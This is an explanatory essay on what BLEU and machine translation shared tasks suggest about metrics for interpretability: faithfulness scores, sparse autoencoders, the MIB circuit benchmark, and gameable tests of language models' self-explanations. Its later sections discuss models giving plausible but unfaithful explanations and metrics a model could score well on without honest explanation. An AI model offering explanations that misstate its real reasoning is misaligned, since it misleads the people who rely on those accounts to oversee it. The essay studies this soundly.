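# What BLEU and machine translation leaderboards teach about metrics for interpretability

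## How BLEU works and what interpretability researchers try to measure

BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", is an automatic score for machine translation. It runs from 0 to 1 (many authors print it as 0 to 100) and reflects how many short word sequences a machine's translation shares with human translations of the same text. Researchers at IBM introduced it in 2001, and within a few years it had become the main metric researchers used to rank their systems and report progress. Organisers also used it to score every entry in shared tasks, which are competitions where many teams solve the same problem on the same data. An early one was the annual evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute, for translation from Chinese and Arabic into English.

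Interpretability research produces explanations of what neural networks compute, such as a sentence with the important words highlighted, a wiring diagram of part of a network, or a label for some internal quantity. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that its methods come with incompatible metrics, which makes it hard to compare the methods or measure progress. Interpretability researchers have begun to respond with benchmarks, leaderboards and a shared task. Translation researchers did the same two decades earlier, and there is a good deal of evidence about the results. How much of that evidence applies to interpretability depends on what the scores in each field measure and whether anyone can check them.

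### Why translation researchers wanted a score

Most sentences have many good translations, so a system's output can't be checked against a single correct answer. The obvious way to tell whether a system has improved is to have people read its output. In the NIST evaluation, two judges scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy. Fluency ranged from "incomprehensible" to "flawless English", and adequacy was how much of the content of a human translation the machine's version also expressed.

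Human evaluation of machine translation is slow. In *Bleu*, a 2001 IBM report with a 2002 conference version, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues wrote that one evaluation took weeks or months. Developers changed their systems daily and needed to know which changes to keep. They couldn't reuse earlier human judgments, because a changed system produces different sentences that someone has to read too. The IBM team thought this delay was holding back good ideas.

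BLEU assumes that a machine translation is better the more closely it resembles a professional human translation. A research group pays once for a set of human reference translations, and a computer can then score any later output against them in seconds. BLEU's creators called it an "understudy" because they meant it to stand in for skilled judges when developers need quick or frequent results.

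### The formula

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens (words or punctuation marks). BLEU is based on n-gram precision, the share of the n-grams in the output that also occur in a reference. A bad translation can have high precision. Papineni and colleagues give the example of an output that consists of "the" seven times, where one reference is "The cat is on the mat". All seven words occur in the reference, so the precision is 7/7. To fix this, they clip the counts, so that an n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in this reference, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

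BLEU combines four clipped n-gram precisions, for n from 1 to 4. Single-word matches show roughly whether the output has the right content, and longer matches show roughly whether it reads naturally. The position of a match in the sentence doesn't affect the score. Because precision falls steeply as n grows, an ordinary average would mostly reflect the single-word matches, so BLEU uses the geometric mean (the fourth root of the product of the four precisions). If any of the four is zero, the whole score is zero. Short texts often have no matching 4-gram, which is one reason to compute BLEU over a whole test set, adding up the matches in all sentences before calculating each precision.

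Precision alone does not register omissions. The two-word output "of the" can have perfect precision for single words and for pairs, as long as some reference contains that phrase. The usual cure is recall, the share of the reference that the output covers, but recall works badly with several references, because a good translation uses one of the possible wordings and leaves out the rest. The IBM team used a brevity penalty, BP, instead. Write c for the length of the output and r for the length of the reference closest to it in length, each summed over the test set. Then

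BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r.

An output nine-tenths as long as its reference loses about a tenth of its score, and one of half the length keeps 37 per cent. The output "of the", against a reference of sixteen words, keeps less than a thousandth. Output that is too long needs no separate penalty, since the surplus n-grams already lower the precision. The complete score is

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

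where p₁ to p₄ are the four clipped precisions.

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) gives an example from the 2005 NIST evaluation, a sentence about a prisoner named Orejuela. The machine's version starts with "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and ends with "which will to Miami, Florida", and there are four references to compare it with. Counting punctuation, the output has 18 tokens, and all but "when" and "taken" occur in at least one reference. That would make 16 matches, but the output has two commas and no reference has more than one, so clipping removes one match and leaves 15.

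| n | Matching n-grams | n-grams in the output | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15 | 18 | .83 |
| 2 | 10 | 17 | .59 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | .31 |
| 4 | 3 | 15 | .20 |

The product of the four precisions is about 0.031, and its fourth root is about 0.42. The reference nearest in length also has 18 tokens, so the brevity penalty is 1 and BLEU is about 0.42.

This score does not mean "42 per cent correct", because it depends heavily on the references, and having more of them gives a translation more chances to match. On a test set of about 500 sentences, Papineni and colleagues found that the same human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two. BLEU scores are comparable only on the same text with the same references, which is partly why BLEU suited shared tasks.

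### The first validation

To show that BLEU scores were meaningful, the IBM team compared them with people's opinions. They took Chinese news stories and five English translations of each. Three came from commercial translation programs and two from people, one of whom was a native speaker of neither Chinese nor English. Scored against two reference translations, the programs got 0.05, 0.08 and 0.09, and the people got 0.19 and 0.26. The team then split the test set into 20 blocks of 25 sentences to check whether these gaps could be due to chance. Even the smallest gap, between the two better programs, was about twice the size needed for statistical significance.

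Twenty judges rated 250 translations of a random subset of the sentences from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Ten were native English speakers, who judged only readability and fluency. The other ten were native Chinese speakers who had lived in the United States for some years. None of the twenty was a professional translator. BLEU ranked the five sets of translations in the same order as the judges did. Its correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the bilingual group.

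Those figures are very high, but they come from five data points, two of which are human translators who scored far above all the programs. A gap like that produces a high correlation almost by itself. The comparison that developers cared about, between two similar versions of one program, barely affects it. The authors knew that people notice subtleties of style that BLEU misses, but they expected these to remain "relatively small effects" for the foreseeable future. By 2006, Callison-Burch and colleagues had reported counterexamples.

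Unlike most later programs, those in the first test had not been built to do well on BLEU. By 2006 many developers used minimum error rate training, which adjusts a translation system's settings to raise its BLEU score directly. This exposes a metric to Goodhart pressure, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which is the tendency of a score to lose its link with what it stands for once people select or optimise for it. A slower process is construct drift, in which people gradually replace the quality a score should measure with whatever it does measure, until researchers routinely say "better translation" when they mean "higher BLEU". Leaderboard chasing is work aimed at a higher rank, whether or not it adds knowledge or usefulness. It can happen even when the score is sound, since a team can spend a year on a gain that is real but too small for any reader to notice.

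### What interpretability researchers produce

Anyone who has a neural network's files can read every number in it, including the weights, which training sets, and the activations, the intermediate values it computes between input and output. A large language model has billions of weights and computes new activations for every word. Interpretability researchers look for a description of these weights and activations that a person can use.

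The simplest kind of description highlights the parts of the input that mattered most. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a film review: "I like this movie. The acting is great." A model classifies it as positive with a confidence of 0.7, and a highlighting method might pick out "like" and "great". Two common scores test these highlights by deleting words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence when the highlighted words are deleted. If confidence falls to 0.4, the score is 0.3, and a higher score is better. Sufficiency compares the confidence on the highlighted words alone with the confidence on the full text, and is high when the highlighted words are enough to produce the same answer.

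Highlighting shows which inputs mattered but not what the network did with them. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch that studies a network's internal workings, tries to find that out. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Their attention heads carry information from one word position to another, and other blocks process it at each position. Researchers can draw the whole computation as a graph, with components as nodes and lines showing how information flows between them. A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour.

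One well-studied circuit continues repeated patterns. After the sequence A B C A B, a model that has picked up the pattern should predict C. Barez and colleagues explain that two attention heads are enough to do this in a small two-layer transformer. The first head copies information about each token into the next position, so the position of C also contains information about the B before it. At the final B, the second head attends to that position and makes the model more likely to predict C.

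To test a claim like this, researchers use ablation. They replace part of the network's internal activity with zeros, an average, or values from a run on another input, then let the rest run as usual and see what changes. A circuit is necessary if ablating it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour remains intact when everything else is ablated. Both tests give a number, such as the fraction of the original performance that remains. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

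Researchers also use ablation to find circuits. One automatic method, ACDC, works backwards from the output, replacing the signal on one connection at a time and discarding the connection if the result changes by less than a chosen threshold. Hsia and colleagues point out that many highlighting methods work in a similar way, by tracking how the output changes on different subsets of the words. The procedure that selects the explanation therefore closely resembles the test that grades it. This overlap between selection and grading arose for BLEU only when developers began to tune their systems on it, but it has existed for some interpretability scores from the start.

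The nodes of a circuit should mean something, but single neurons often don't, because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network meant to recover those directions. It approximates an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The encoder computes a list of coefficients z, most of them zero, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions, scaled by their coefficients, to give a reconstruction x̂. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. The SAEs had 73,728 directions, 32 times the number of dimensions in the activations, with a target of between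 80 and 320 active at a time.

The standard training objective is to minimise the average, over a large number of activations, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the total size of the m coefficients, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers would like to penalise the number of active directions, but that number does not change when a coefficient changes slightly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. They penalise the total size instead.

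Barez and colleagues describe a loophole that the substitution opens. A network can shrink all its coefficients and lengthen the directions to compensate, which lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active directions. Designers usually prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at one. The loophole is a small example of Goodhart pressure, and an easy case because the problem is visible in the formula.

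Neither term of the objective refers to meaning. The method assumes that good reconstruction and few active directions will yield the concepts a model really uses, which Korznikov and colleagues call a "fundamental premise." To say what a direction stands for, a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate it most strongly and writes a short description, which also needs a score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) treats this score as a function of a network, a set of test inputs and a description. The paper reports that researchers have not agreed on which function to use, and that different papers often use different ones without a theoretical justification. It calls for meta-evaluation, which means testing the metric itself, typically by comparing its scores with a more trusted criterion. The IBM team's comparison of BLEU with twenty judges was a meta-evaluation.

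### Faithful and plausible explanations

Most of these scores are supposed to measure faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines this as how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will learn to produce convincing ones, but nothing in that training ties them to what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. They think this may be the worst case, since the judge will rely on the explanation.

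One might hope to get around the problem by measuring whether explanations help people. Their counterexample is an invented system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions with the system than without it. The highlights would still be random, and useless as an account of how the model reached its answer. (For a user who only wants to know when to trust the model, such a system would be worth having, so usefulness deserves a measurement of its own.)

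Researchers also use "faithfulness" to name particular metrics, such as the share of a model's performance that a circuit preserves when they ablate the rest of the model. Whether a given metric tracks faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense is an empirical question, as it was with BLEU and translation quality.

### No bilingual reader for neural networks

Researchers can check BLEU scores against human judgement. Someone who knows both languages can read the Chinese source and the English translation and say whether the translation is good. These judgements are noisy, and the IBM team had to allow for some judges being more generous than others. But they don't depend on BLEU, and a research group can collect more of them whenever it doubts the score.

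Nobody can look up in this way what a large model is computing. The numbers are all available, but nobody can read off them the description that an explanation is supposed to match. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also rule out answer keys written by people. ERASER, a benchmark for methods that highlight parts of the input, supplies passages that human annotators marked as the grounds for the right answer. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, counts these among the resources for assessing faithfulness, while noting that they cover few tasks and that several explanations may be valid at once. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection is more basic, since the annotators' marks show how a person would reach the answer,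 and a model may reach it differently. Their view seems stronger, at least for any model that might be right for the wrong reasons.

Korznikov and colleagues note that it is difficult to say whether a sparse autoencoder has found a model's true features without a list of those features. Barez and colleagues leave open whether explanations of a network's mechanisms have an objective ground truth, because several descriptions, at different levels of detail, can fit the same behaviour.

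Even close study of a small network may not settle how it works. Barez and colleagues describe three teams that carefully studied networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. These networks are far simpler than a language model. In 2023, the first team explained the algorithm that the networks learn. In 2024, the second argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025, the third showed that both explanations were incomplete and offered a broader one that covered both earlier ones.

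Interpretability researchers have one advantage over translators because they can experiment on the thing they want to explain. They can rerun a network as often as they like and change any activation in it, and the result does not depend on anyone's taste. But judging faithfulness from that result requires a further assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg find three such assumptions behind the tests in the literature: that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, that a model treats similar inputs alike only if its reasoning about them is similar, and that the parts of an input contribute independently. They do not endorse any of the three, and the third has drawn justified criticism.

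Hsia and colleagues stress another problem with deleting words. A film review with a tenth of its words missing, or with only that tenth left, does not look like anything a person would write. The model's confidence may drop because the important words are gone or only because the text has become strange, and the comprehensiveness score is the same in both cases.

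## What common scoring did for machine translation, and its first trials in interpretability

Translation researchers knew BLEU was a crude measure, but they built yearly competitions around it. Admirers of those competitions now recommend the format to other fields, and interpretability researchers have been trying it since 2021.

### Evaluation as a condition of funding

Scoring everyone on the same data is older than BLEU. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, describe an AI boom in the late 1970s, followed by a bust and a long "winter". Charles Wayne restarted American funding in the mid-1980s with a programme that emphasised evaluation, and they believe no other sort of programme could have got money at the time. DARPA (the US Defense Department's research agency) and NIST later ran repeated evaluations of speech recognition and document retrieval, with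 many participants.

The annual NIST evaluation of machine translation began in the early 2000s under a DARPA programme called TIDES. NIST computed BLEU scores for the entries and human judges also rated the output, so each round was a new check on BLEU. In 2005, the entry that the judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU score.

The six fully automatic systems in that comparison were much alike. Callison-Burch and colleagues report that all six were phrase-based, meaning they translated short runs of words using tables learned from existing translations. All were trained on the same collection of texts, and most were tuned to raise their BLEU scores. Using the same data made the comparison fair and may also have made the systems more similar, though perhaps every team chose the phrase-based method because it worked best.

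### WMT and the price of entry

The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation, or WMT, has run a shared task since 2005, at first for European languages only. Koehn and Monz organised the second edition and describe it in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (2006). Fourteen teams from 11 institutions took part, ranging from companies to individual graduate students.

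The organisers wanted to attract newcomers in 2006, so they gave away nearly everything an entrant needed. They provided around 700,000 sentence pairs from the European Parliament for each of three language pairs, further texts for development, and a complete translation system with a script to train it. This free system did about as well as the best entries of 2005.

There was no money to pay judges, so participants and other volunteers spent about 180 hours judging the translations. Each judge saw five systems' versions of a sentence side by side, never including one from the judge's own institution. The organisers collected 300 to 400 judgements of each kind per system, fewer than NIST's 694 in 2004 and 532 in 2005. These were enough to distinguish only about half of the pairs of systems with statistical confidence. BLEU, which the organisers computed on 3,064 sentences, distinguished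 three quarters of the pairs. Scoring more sentences lets an automatic metric detect smaller differences between systems, whether or not a reader would notice them.

The organisers also added 1,064 sentences from newspaper-style editorials to the test at a late stage, without telling the entrants. The average BLEU score fell from 26.6 on parliamentary text to 20.4 on the editorials, and the judges' average adequacy score fell from 3.6 to 3.1. Only Systran, a commercial rule-based program that nobody had tuned to parliamentary text, avoided a considerable drop. Much of what the other systems had learned was evidently specific to parliamentary debates.

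The judging was much larger the following year. *Evaluating Evaluation* (Koehn, 2007) reports more than 100 judges, 330 hours and over 81,000 judgements on 88 submissions. The organisers put most of their effort into questions about evaluation, and compared 11 automatic metrics with the human rankings. WMT thus produced new human judgements each year, which anyone could use to test BLEU or a proposed replacement. In the long run, this by-product may have been more useful than the rankings.

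### Did the competitions speed up the field?

The linguist Mark Liberman calls this arrangement the common task framework. Organisers publish training data, teams compete at one well-defined task, and a referee automatically scores their entries on test data that the teams never see. This makes it hard for a team to fool itself about whether an idea works. Small gains become visible, and they add up over the years because everyone can adopt whatever did well last time.

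Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common task method* cites the statistician David Donoho's view that Google Translate, like voice recognition and fingerprint unlocking on phones, owes its success to decades of common tasks.

WMT's free baseline is good evidence for one part of the argument, because it shows a year's best practice reaching everybody within months. The larger claim is hard to test, because there was no translation field without competitions to compare against, and the supply of text and computing power grew over the same years. To measure the effect of text alone, Callison-Burch and colleagues trained the same phrase-based software on a full corpus of French and English and on various fractions of it. The version trained on one sixty-fourth of the data scored only slightly above a rule-based program on BLEU, and the full version scored higher still. Since the software was the same,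 a decade's rise in BLEU could also come largely from more data rather than better ideas.

BLEU also came too late to have started the turn towards statistical methods. According to *Whether Something Works*, the organisers of a 1992 conference in Montreal already sensed opinion moving towards these methods, and subtitled their meeting "Empiricist versus Rationalist Methods in MT". The IBM report on BLEU came nine years later, and the metric then made statistical systems easier to develop.

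Donoho's examples are also all successes. A fair test would include fields that ran common tasks for years and got little from them, though such cases make less interesting stories. Church and Hestness suggest that competitions help in a different way, because sponsors pay for research they can see being measured. If so, a competition could speed up a field even when nobody learns much from the ranking. Common tasks probably helped machine translation by spreading good methods and keeping money coming in. The record doesn't show how much they helped compared with more text and faster computers.

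### Ideas that did not raise BLEU

A field that measures progress by one score will tend to drop ideas that leave the score unchanged. Callison-Burch and colleagues point to two ideas that may have been dropped for this reason. One is word-sense disambiguation, such as working out whether "bank" refers to a river or to money. Researchers who added it to a statistical translation system in 2005 found no improvement. The other is syntax. Teams in 2003 and 2004 tried to give their systems information about grammatical structure, but BLEU did not rise.

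BLEU could easily have missed a real benefit in both cases. A system that picks the right sense of "bank", a river's edge rather than a lender, may change only one word in a sentence, and such sentences may be rare in the test set. BLEU gives that word no more weight than a corrected "the", even though it changes the sentence's meaning. Callison-Burch and colleagues therefore think BLEU is the wrong tool for detecting improvements that are rare or that its formula does not model. They suggest that the older work on word senses and syntax may deserve "a second look", with human judges who concentrate on the relevant words.

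They did not take that second look themselves, so the ideas may have been as unhelpful as they seemed. Some teams also kept using syntax. Microsoft's entry at WMT in 2006 used dependency trees, which record the grammatical relations between words, and Carnegie Mellon entered a tree-based system in 2007. The evidence shows that researchers judged some ideas unpromising using a score badly suited to those ideas, but not that BLEU ended a good line of research.

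### A competition to explain translation scores

One early competition between explanation methods was about machine translation. In *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation*, Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2021) asked for programs that rate a translation without a reference translation, then explain the rating by scoring how likely each word is to be an error. Six teams took part. For the test set, bilingual annotators rated about 4,600 translations in four language pairs and highlighted the wrong words, which cost about 4,000 euros.

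One of the measures, AUC, is the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen wrong word a higher score than a randomly chosen correct word in the same sentence. Random guessing gives about 0.5. The winning team, from a Japanese research institute, reached 0.95 on translations from Romanian into English, and the best entry with no training on word labels reached 0.88. For translations from Russian into German, the gap was wider, at 0.93 against 0.79.

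The winners machine-translated large collections of text, compared the results with human translations, and labelled the words that did not match as errors. They then trained a network to pick out such words and to predict three automatic scores, including BLEU. Several other teams instead tried to work out which words affect an existing rating program. The organisers had asked entrants in this track to use no word-level supervision, and they described the winning entry as a mixed case.

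Fomicheva and colleagues said they aimed to measure plausibility, meaning how closely the programs' highlights resemble people's. The scoring does not test whether the highlighted words influenced the rating they were supposed to explain. For German into Chinese, the winner found wrong words with an AUC of 0.85, but its ratings had a correlation of only 0.29 with the human ones. Another team's ratings had a correlation of 0.50, with an AUC of 0.63. The human ratings for this language pair were noisy, which lowers any correlation. Still, if a program finds the errors but rates the translations inaccurately, its ratings probably do not depend much on the errors it found. The winner is the better choice for finding mistakes in translations, but the ranking is little help in understanding why a program gave the rating it did.

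### A benchmark for circuits

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests explanations against the model itself. It has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find where a model stores a particular concept. The models range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million weights, to Llama-3.1, with 8 billion.

In the best-known task, a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The others are adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The benchmark includes the Mary-and-John and arithmetic tasks because researchers had already studied them heavily, and the two question-answering tasks because hardly anyone had, which helps expose methods tailored to familiar examples. Entrants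 upload their circuits, and the organisers run them on a private test set. For the Mary-and-John task, even the names and objects in that set are new.

To score a circuit, researchers pair each prompt with an altered one that has a different answer. Suppose that in the altered prompt Mary gives the apple, so that the answer is "John". They run the model on the original prompt but overwrite everything outside the circuit with activations from the altered prompt. Then they measure m, the gap between the model's raw scores (logits) for the two names. The faithfulness of the circuit is

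f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where C is the circuit, N is the full model, and ∅ is the "empty circuit", with every component overwritten. Say the full model prefers "Mary" by 4 points, and the fully overwritten model prefers "John" by 4, so that m(∅) is −4. A circuit that prefers "Mary" by 2 points has a faithfulness of 6/8, or 0.75. At 1 the circuit has exactly the full model's preference.

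A bigger circuit usually scores better, so a single value of f says little about the method that found it. The benchmark asks for circuits of many sizes, from a thousandth of the model's connections upwards, and takes an area under a curve. With k for the proportion of connections that a circuit C_k keeps,

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, both from k = 0 to k = 1.

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, should be high, and CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, should be close to zero. Mueller and colleagues present these areas as a way to reward circuits for being small as well as faithful, but the reward for smallness is weak. Circuits with more than a tenth of the connections occupy nine tenths of the range of k, so the small circuits that a person might hope to understand contribute little to either area.

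CPR can exceed 1 because some components of a network suppress the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out can favour "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. Overwriting such a component may even help the circuit, because on the altered prompt the component suppresses "John", the wrong answer to the original prompt. In the example above, a circuit that favours "Mary" by 8 points has a faithfulness of 12/8, or 1.5. It does the task better than the model but describes the model no more accurately than a circuit that scores 0.5. CPR rewards the higher score, while CMD penalises its distance from 1. Mueller and colleagues intend CPR for finding the components that support an ability, and CMD for finding the whole algorithm, including the components that hurt performance.

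The two scores can lead to very different circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a method that estimates the effect of replacing each connection without testing each replacement. On the Mary-and-John task in Gemma-2, the method's CPR is 3.20 and its CMD is 0.04. The same circuits could not produce both numbers, because an average faithfulness of about 3 is about 2 away from the full model's 1. Presumably the method keeps the most helpful connections for one score and the most influential ones, helpful or harmful, for the other. A researcher using this method to find a circuit therefore has to choose first which score the circuit should do well on.

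### Looking for one concept at a time

The second track starts from a hypothesis about how a model solves a task. For addition, the hypothesis is that the model carries the one, which is needed for 17 + 25 but not for 30 + 47. To test a claim about where the model stores the carry, researchers run it on 17 + 25 and replace the contents of that place with what it holds during 30 + 47. If the claim is right, the model should lose the carry and answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

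Another task, RAVEL, uses facts about cities. Swapping the "continent" part of a city's representation should change the model's answer about the continent but not its answers about language and country.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best of the methods that Mueller and colleagues tried. It trains directions in the activations to maximise the same score that the benchmark reports, though on separate training examples, so its success is unsurprising, as Mueller and colleagues say. Sparse autoencoders did worse than many people would have hoped. Their features were generally no better than the plain dimensions of the activations, and sometimes clearly worse. For the answer to the colour questions in Gemma-2, they scored 76, against 89 for the plain dimensions. The comparison with DAS is uneven, because an autoencoder learns its features without information about which concept a test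 will involve. The comparison with plain dimensions is fairer, because the same procedure picked the relevant features and dimensions. A common test is useful for producing findings like this, which advocates of a popular method have little reason to look for.

### The BlackboxNLP shared task

In 2025 Arad and colleagues turned MIB into a competition at BlackboxNLP, a yearly workshop on interpreting language models. Four teams entered ten methods. The workshop received 99 submissions in all (BlackboxNLP, 2025), so most of its community did not enter the competition. Two organisers helped write one of the entries, and two of the four teams had nearly the same members. WMT also started small, and Koehn, one of its organisers, entered his own system in 2006.

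The entries did bring gains. One team averaged the scores that four different methods gave to each connection. On the Mary-and-John task, this average reached a CPR of 2.43 in GPT-2, against 2.30 for the best earlier method, and 1.88 against 1.63 in Qwen-2.5. Another team used many random resamples of the training data to estimate each connection's effect, and dropped the connections whose effect kept changing between helpful and harmful. This entry did especially well on CMD, but the earlier methods had left little room for improvement, and a typical gain was from 0.03 to 0.02. On the colour questions in Llama-3.1 it did much worse than an existing method, with 0.45 against 0.09.

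Many results are missing. The averaging method has scores for only three of the 11 combinations of model and task, perhaps because the team lacked computing power or time. Arad and colleagues name no clear winner and write that "the best method appears to depend on the chosen metric."

When two metrics disagreed at WMT, the organisers could check which one agreed better with human judges. BlackboxNLP had no such judgments to compare its metrics with. MIB includes one specially built model with a known circuit, but the results list no scores on it for the competition entries. For now, the choice between CPR and CMD depends on what a researcher wants a circuit for.

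The only team in the second track added non-linear steps to DAS, a linear method that rotates the space of activations and picks out some directions. The table shows the percentage of successful swaps on RAVEL in Llama-3.1, averaged over the model's layers.

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| Non-linear version | 83 | 70 | 72 |
| Simpler non-linear version | 84 | 70 | 72 |

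These are the largest gains in the competition, but the organisers warn that a flexible enough map can find almost any variable in a model, including one the model does not have, as other researchers had shown earlier that year. The map itself may have learned which continent Paris is on, in which case the score would reflect what the map learned rather than what the model represents. Arad and colleagues ask for more controls before anyone concludes that the new methods have found real variables.

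Two details in their results reduce the worry but don't remove it. The simpler version did just as well, though it has much less capacity to learn things for itself. It also scored 53 against DAS's 54 at finding the carry in Llama's additions, and we would expect a map that can find anything to score higher. The team did not try the more flexible version on that task.

The leaderboard stayed open after the workshop, but the organisers of BlackboxNLP 2026 turned their emphasis to reproducibility. They called for papers in a special track on the subject, and their announcement lists no new leaderboard competition. In a related Reproducibility Challenge, they invite researchers to test a published result against stronger baselines, including random ones, or on other models and data, and they explicitly welcome negative results. WMT's organisers had also put much of their effort into checking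 their own measurements, though they kept the competition going.

### Whether interpretability needs a scoreboard

Mueller and colleagues make the practical argument for their benchmark that nobody can tell whether a new method is an advance while each paper improvises its own comparison. Barez and colleagues make a similar complaint about incompatible metrics. Mueller and colleagues also acknowledge that a benchmark is "a claim as to what should be considered important to a field." Their claim is that interpretability researchers should be able to locate a mechanism or concept precisely and confirm it by experiment.

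Others have doubted that a score is the right standard. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and colleagues, proposed natural science as a model for interpretability. Researchers would study a neural network much as biologists study an organism, and would require each claim about it to be falsifiable. The three teams that studied networks trained on group operations worked roughly this way. A leaderboard would have been little use to them, because they disagreed about what to look for.

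The case for a benchmark is strongest when several methods are meant to find the same concept. Without a common test, the weak results for sparse autoencoders could easily have been blamed on one team's choice of task. But someone has to choose the concept first, and Mueller and colleagues note that a model's concepts may not match the ones people use for the same task. In their addition task, for example, every method they tried found the carry in Gemma-2 at about the rate of chance. The model may store the carry in a form these methods can't detect, or it may add without carrying. A higher score from a future method would not settle which is true if that method could have learned to compute the carry itself, so someone will have to study how Gemma adds.

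## What the formulas allow: good scores for bad translations and bad explanations

Sometimes a metric's formula is enough to show that a bad translation or explanation can score well, without recruiting judges or training a model. Critics of BLEU worked out such cases in 2006, and interpretability researchers have since proved similar results about some of their own metrics.

### Shuffling a translation

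Because BLEU ignores the position of a match, many different sentences can share a score, and Callison-Burch and colleagues estimated how many. Their example, a machine-translated sentence about Orejuela, has a BLEU score of about 0.42. Cutting the sentence wherever two neighbouring tokens do not appear side by side in any reference leaves eight pieces: "appeared calm", "when", "he was", "taken", "to the American plane", a comma, "which will", and "to Miami, Florida" with its full stop.

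Every matching pair of tokens lies inside one of these pieces. So does every matching run of three or four, since it consists of matching pairs. Putting the pieces in a different order therefore destroys no matches, and it leaves the length and the brevity penalty alone. One possible order is:

> taken when to the American plane he was, which will appeared calm to Miami, Florida.

This also scores 0.42. In general, a sentence of k tokens has k − 1 neighbouring pairs. If b of them match, there are k − 1 − b places to cut, which gives k − b pieces and

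(k − b)! = (k − b) × (k − b − 1) × … × 1

ways to arrange them. Here k is 18 and b is 10, so there are 8! = 40,320 arrangements. None scores lower than the original, and a few score higher by accident. For example, putting "he was" directly before "to Miami" creates the pair "was to", which occurs in one of the references. For some longer sentences from a leading entry in the 2005 NIST evaluation, the number of arrangements is above 10⁷³.

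A worse sentence can also score higher. Replacing "taken" in the scrambled version with "quite", a word from one of the references, raises the number of matching words from 15 to 16 and the score from 0.418 to 0.425. No reader would prefer the result to what the machine wrote.

Callison-Burch and colleagues also build bad translations by drawing different n-grams from the references. One starts "was being led to the calm as he was would take carry him". It has as many matches of each length as the machine's sentence but mentions neither Miami nor a plane. (It is one token shorter, which changes the score only in the third decimal place.) In the count of single-word matches, losing "Miami" lowers the score no more than losing "the". Words that match nothing can be replaced with any other words that match nothing without changing the score. The researchers suggest replacing "when" and "taken"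 with "black" and "helicopters".

Extra references are supposed to make BLEU fairer to legitimate variation, but they also make this kind of mixing easier because a nonsensical sentence has more fragments to match. Two translators rendered the same original word as "take" and "carry", and a machine can get credit for using both.

The authors call this "a theoretical point" because they made up the variants themselves, and they note that the slack shrinks as translations improve. If a sentence matches a reference exactly, all k − 1 pairs match and the formula gives 1! = 1, so only one order remains. But the slack depends on how closely the wording matches a reference, so a careful translation with unusual wording can have as much slack as a bad one. Even the human translators in the IBM test scored far below 1.

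### An explanation that repeats the question

Language models can explain their answers in words. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) examines several ways to score how faithful these explanations are. One is the counterfactual test, which Atanasova and colleagues proposed in 2023. Researchers insert a word into the input and see whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the explanation should mention that word.

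In one example, a model has to decide whether a text implies that an older man is outdoors. The text describes him sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building. At first the model gives nearly all the probability to the answer that the text leaves the question open. When the word "greyish" is added before "building", the model gives a probability of 93.8 per cent to the answer that he is outdoors. Its explanation mentions the sweeping but not the colour of the building, so the explanation fails the test.

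I is 1 if the inserted word changes the answer and 0 otherwise. E is 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 otherwise. The score on the counterfactual test is the average of E over the cases where I = 1. Siegel and colleagues call a metric α-gameable if some model can score α on it while E and I are statistically independent. Such a model's explanations are just as likely to mention an inserted word that didn't change the answer as one that did.

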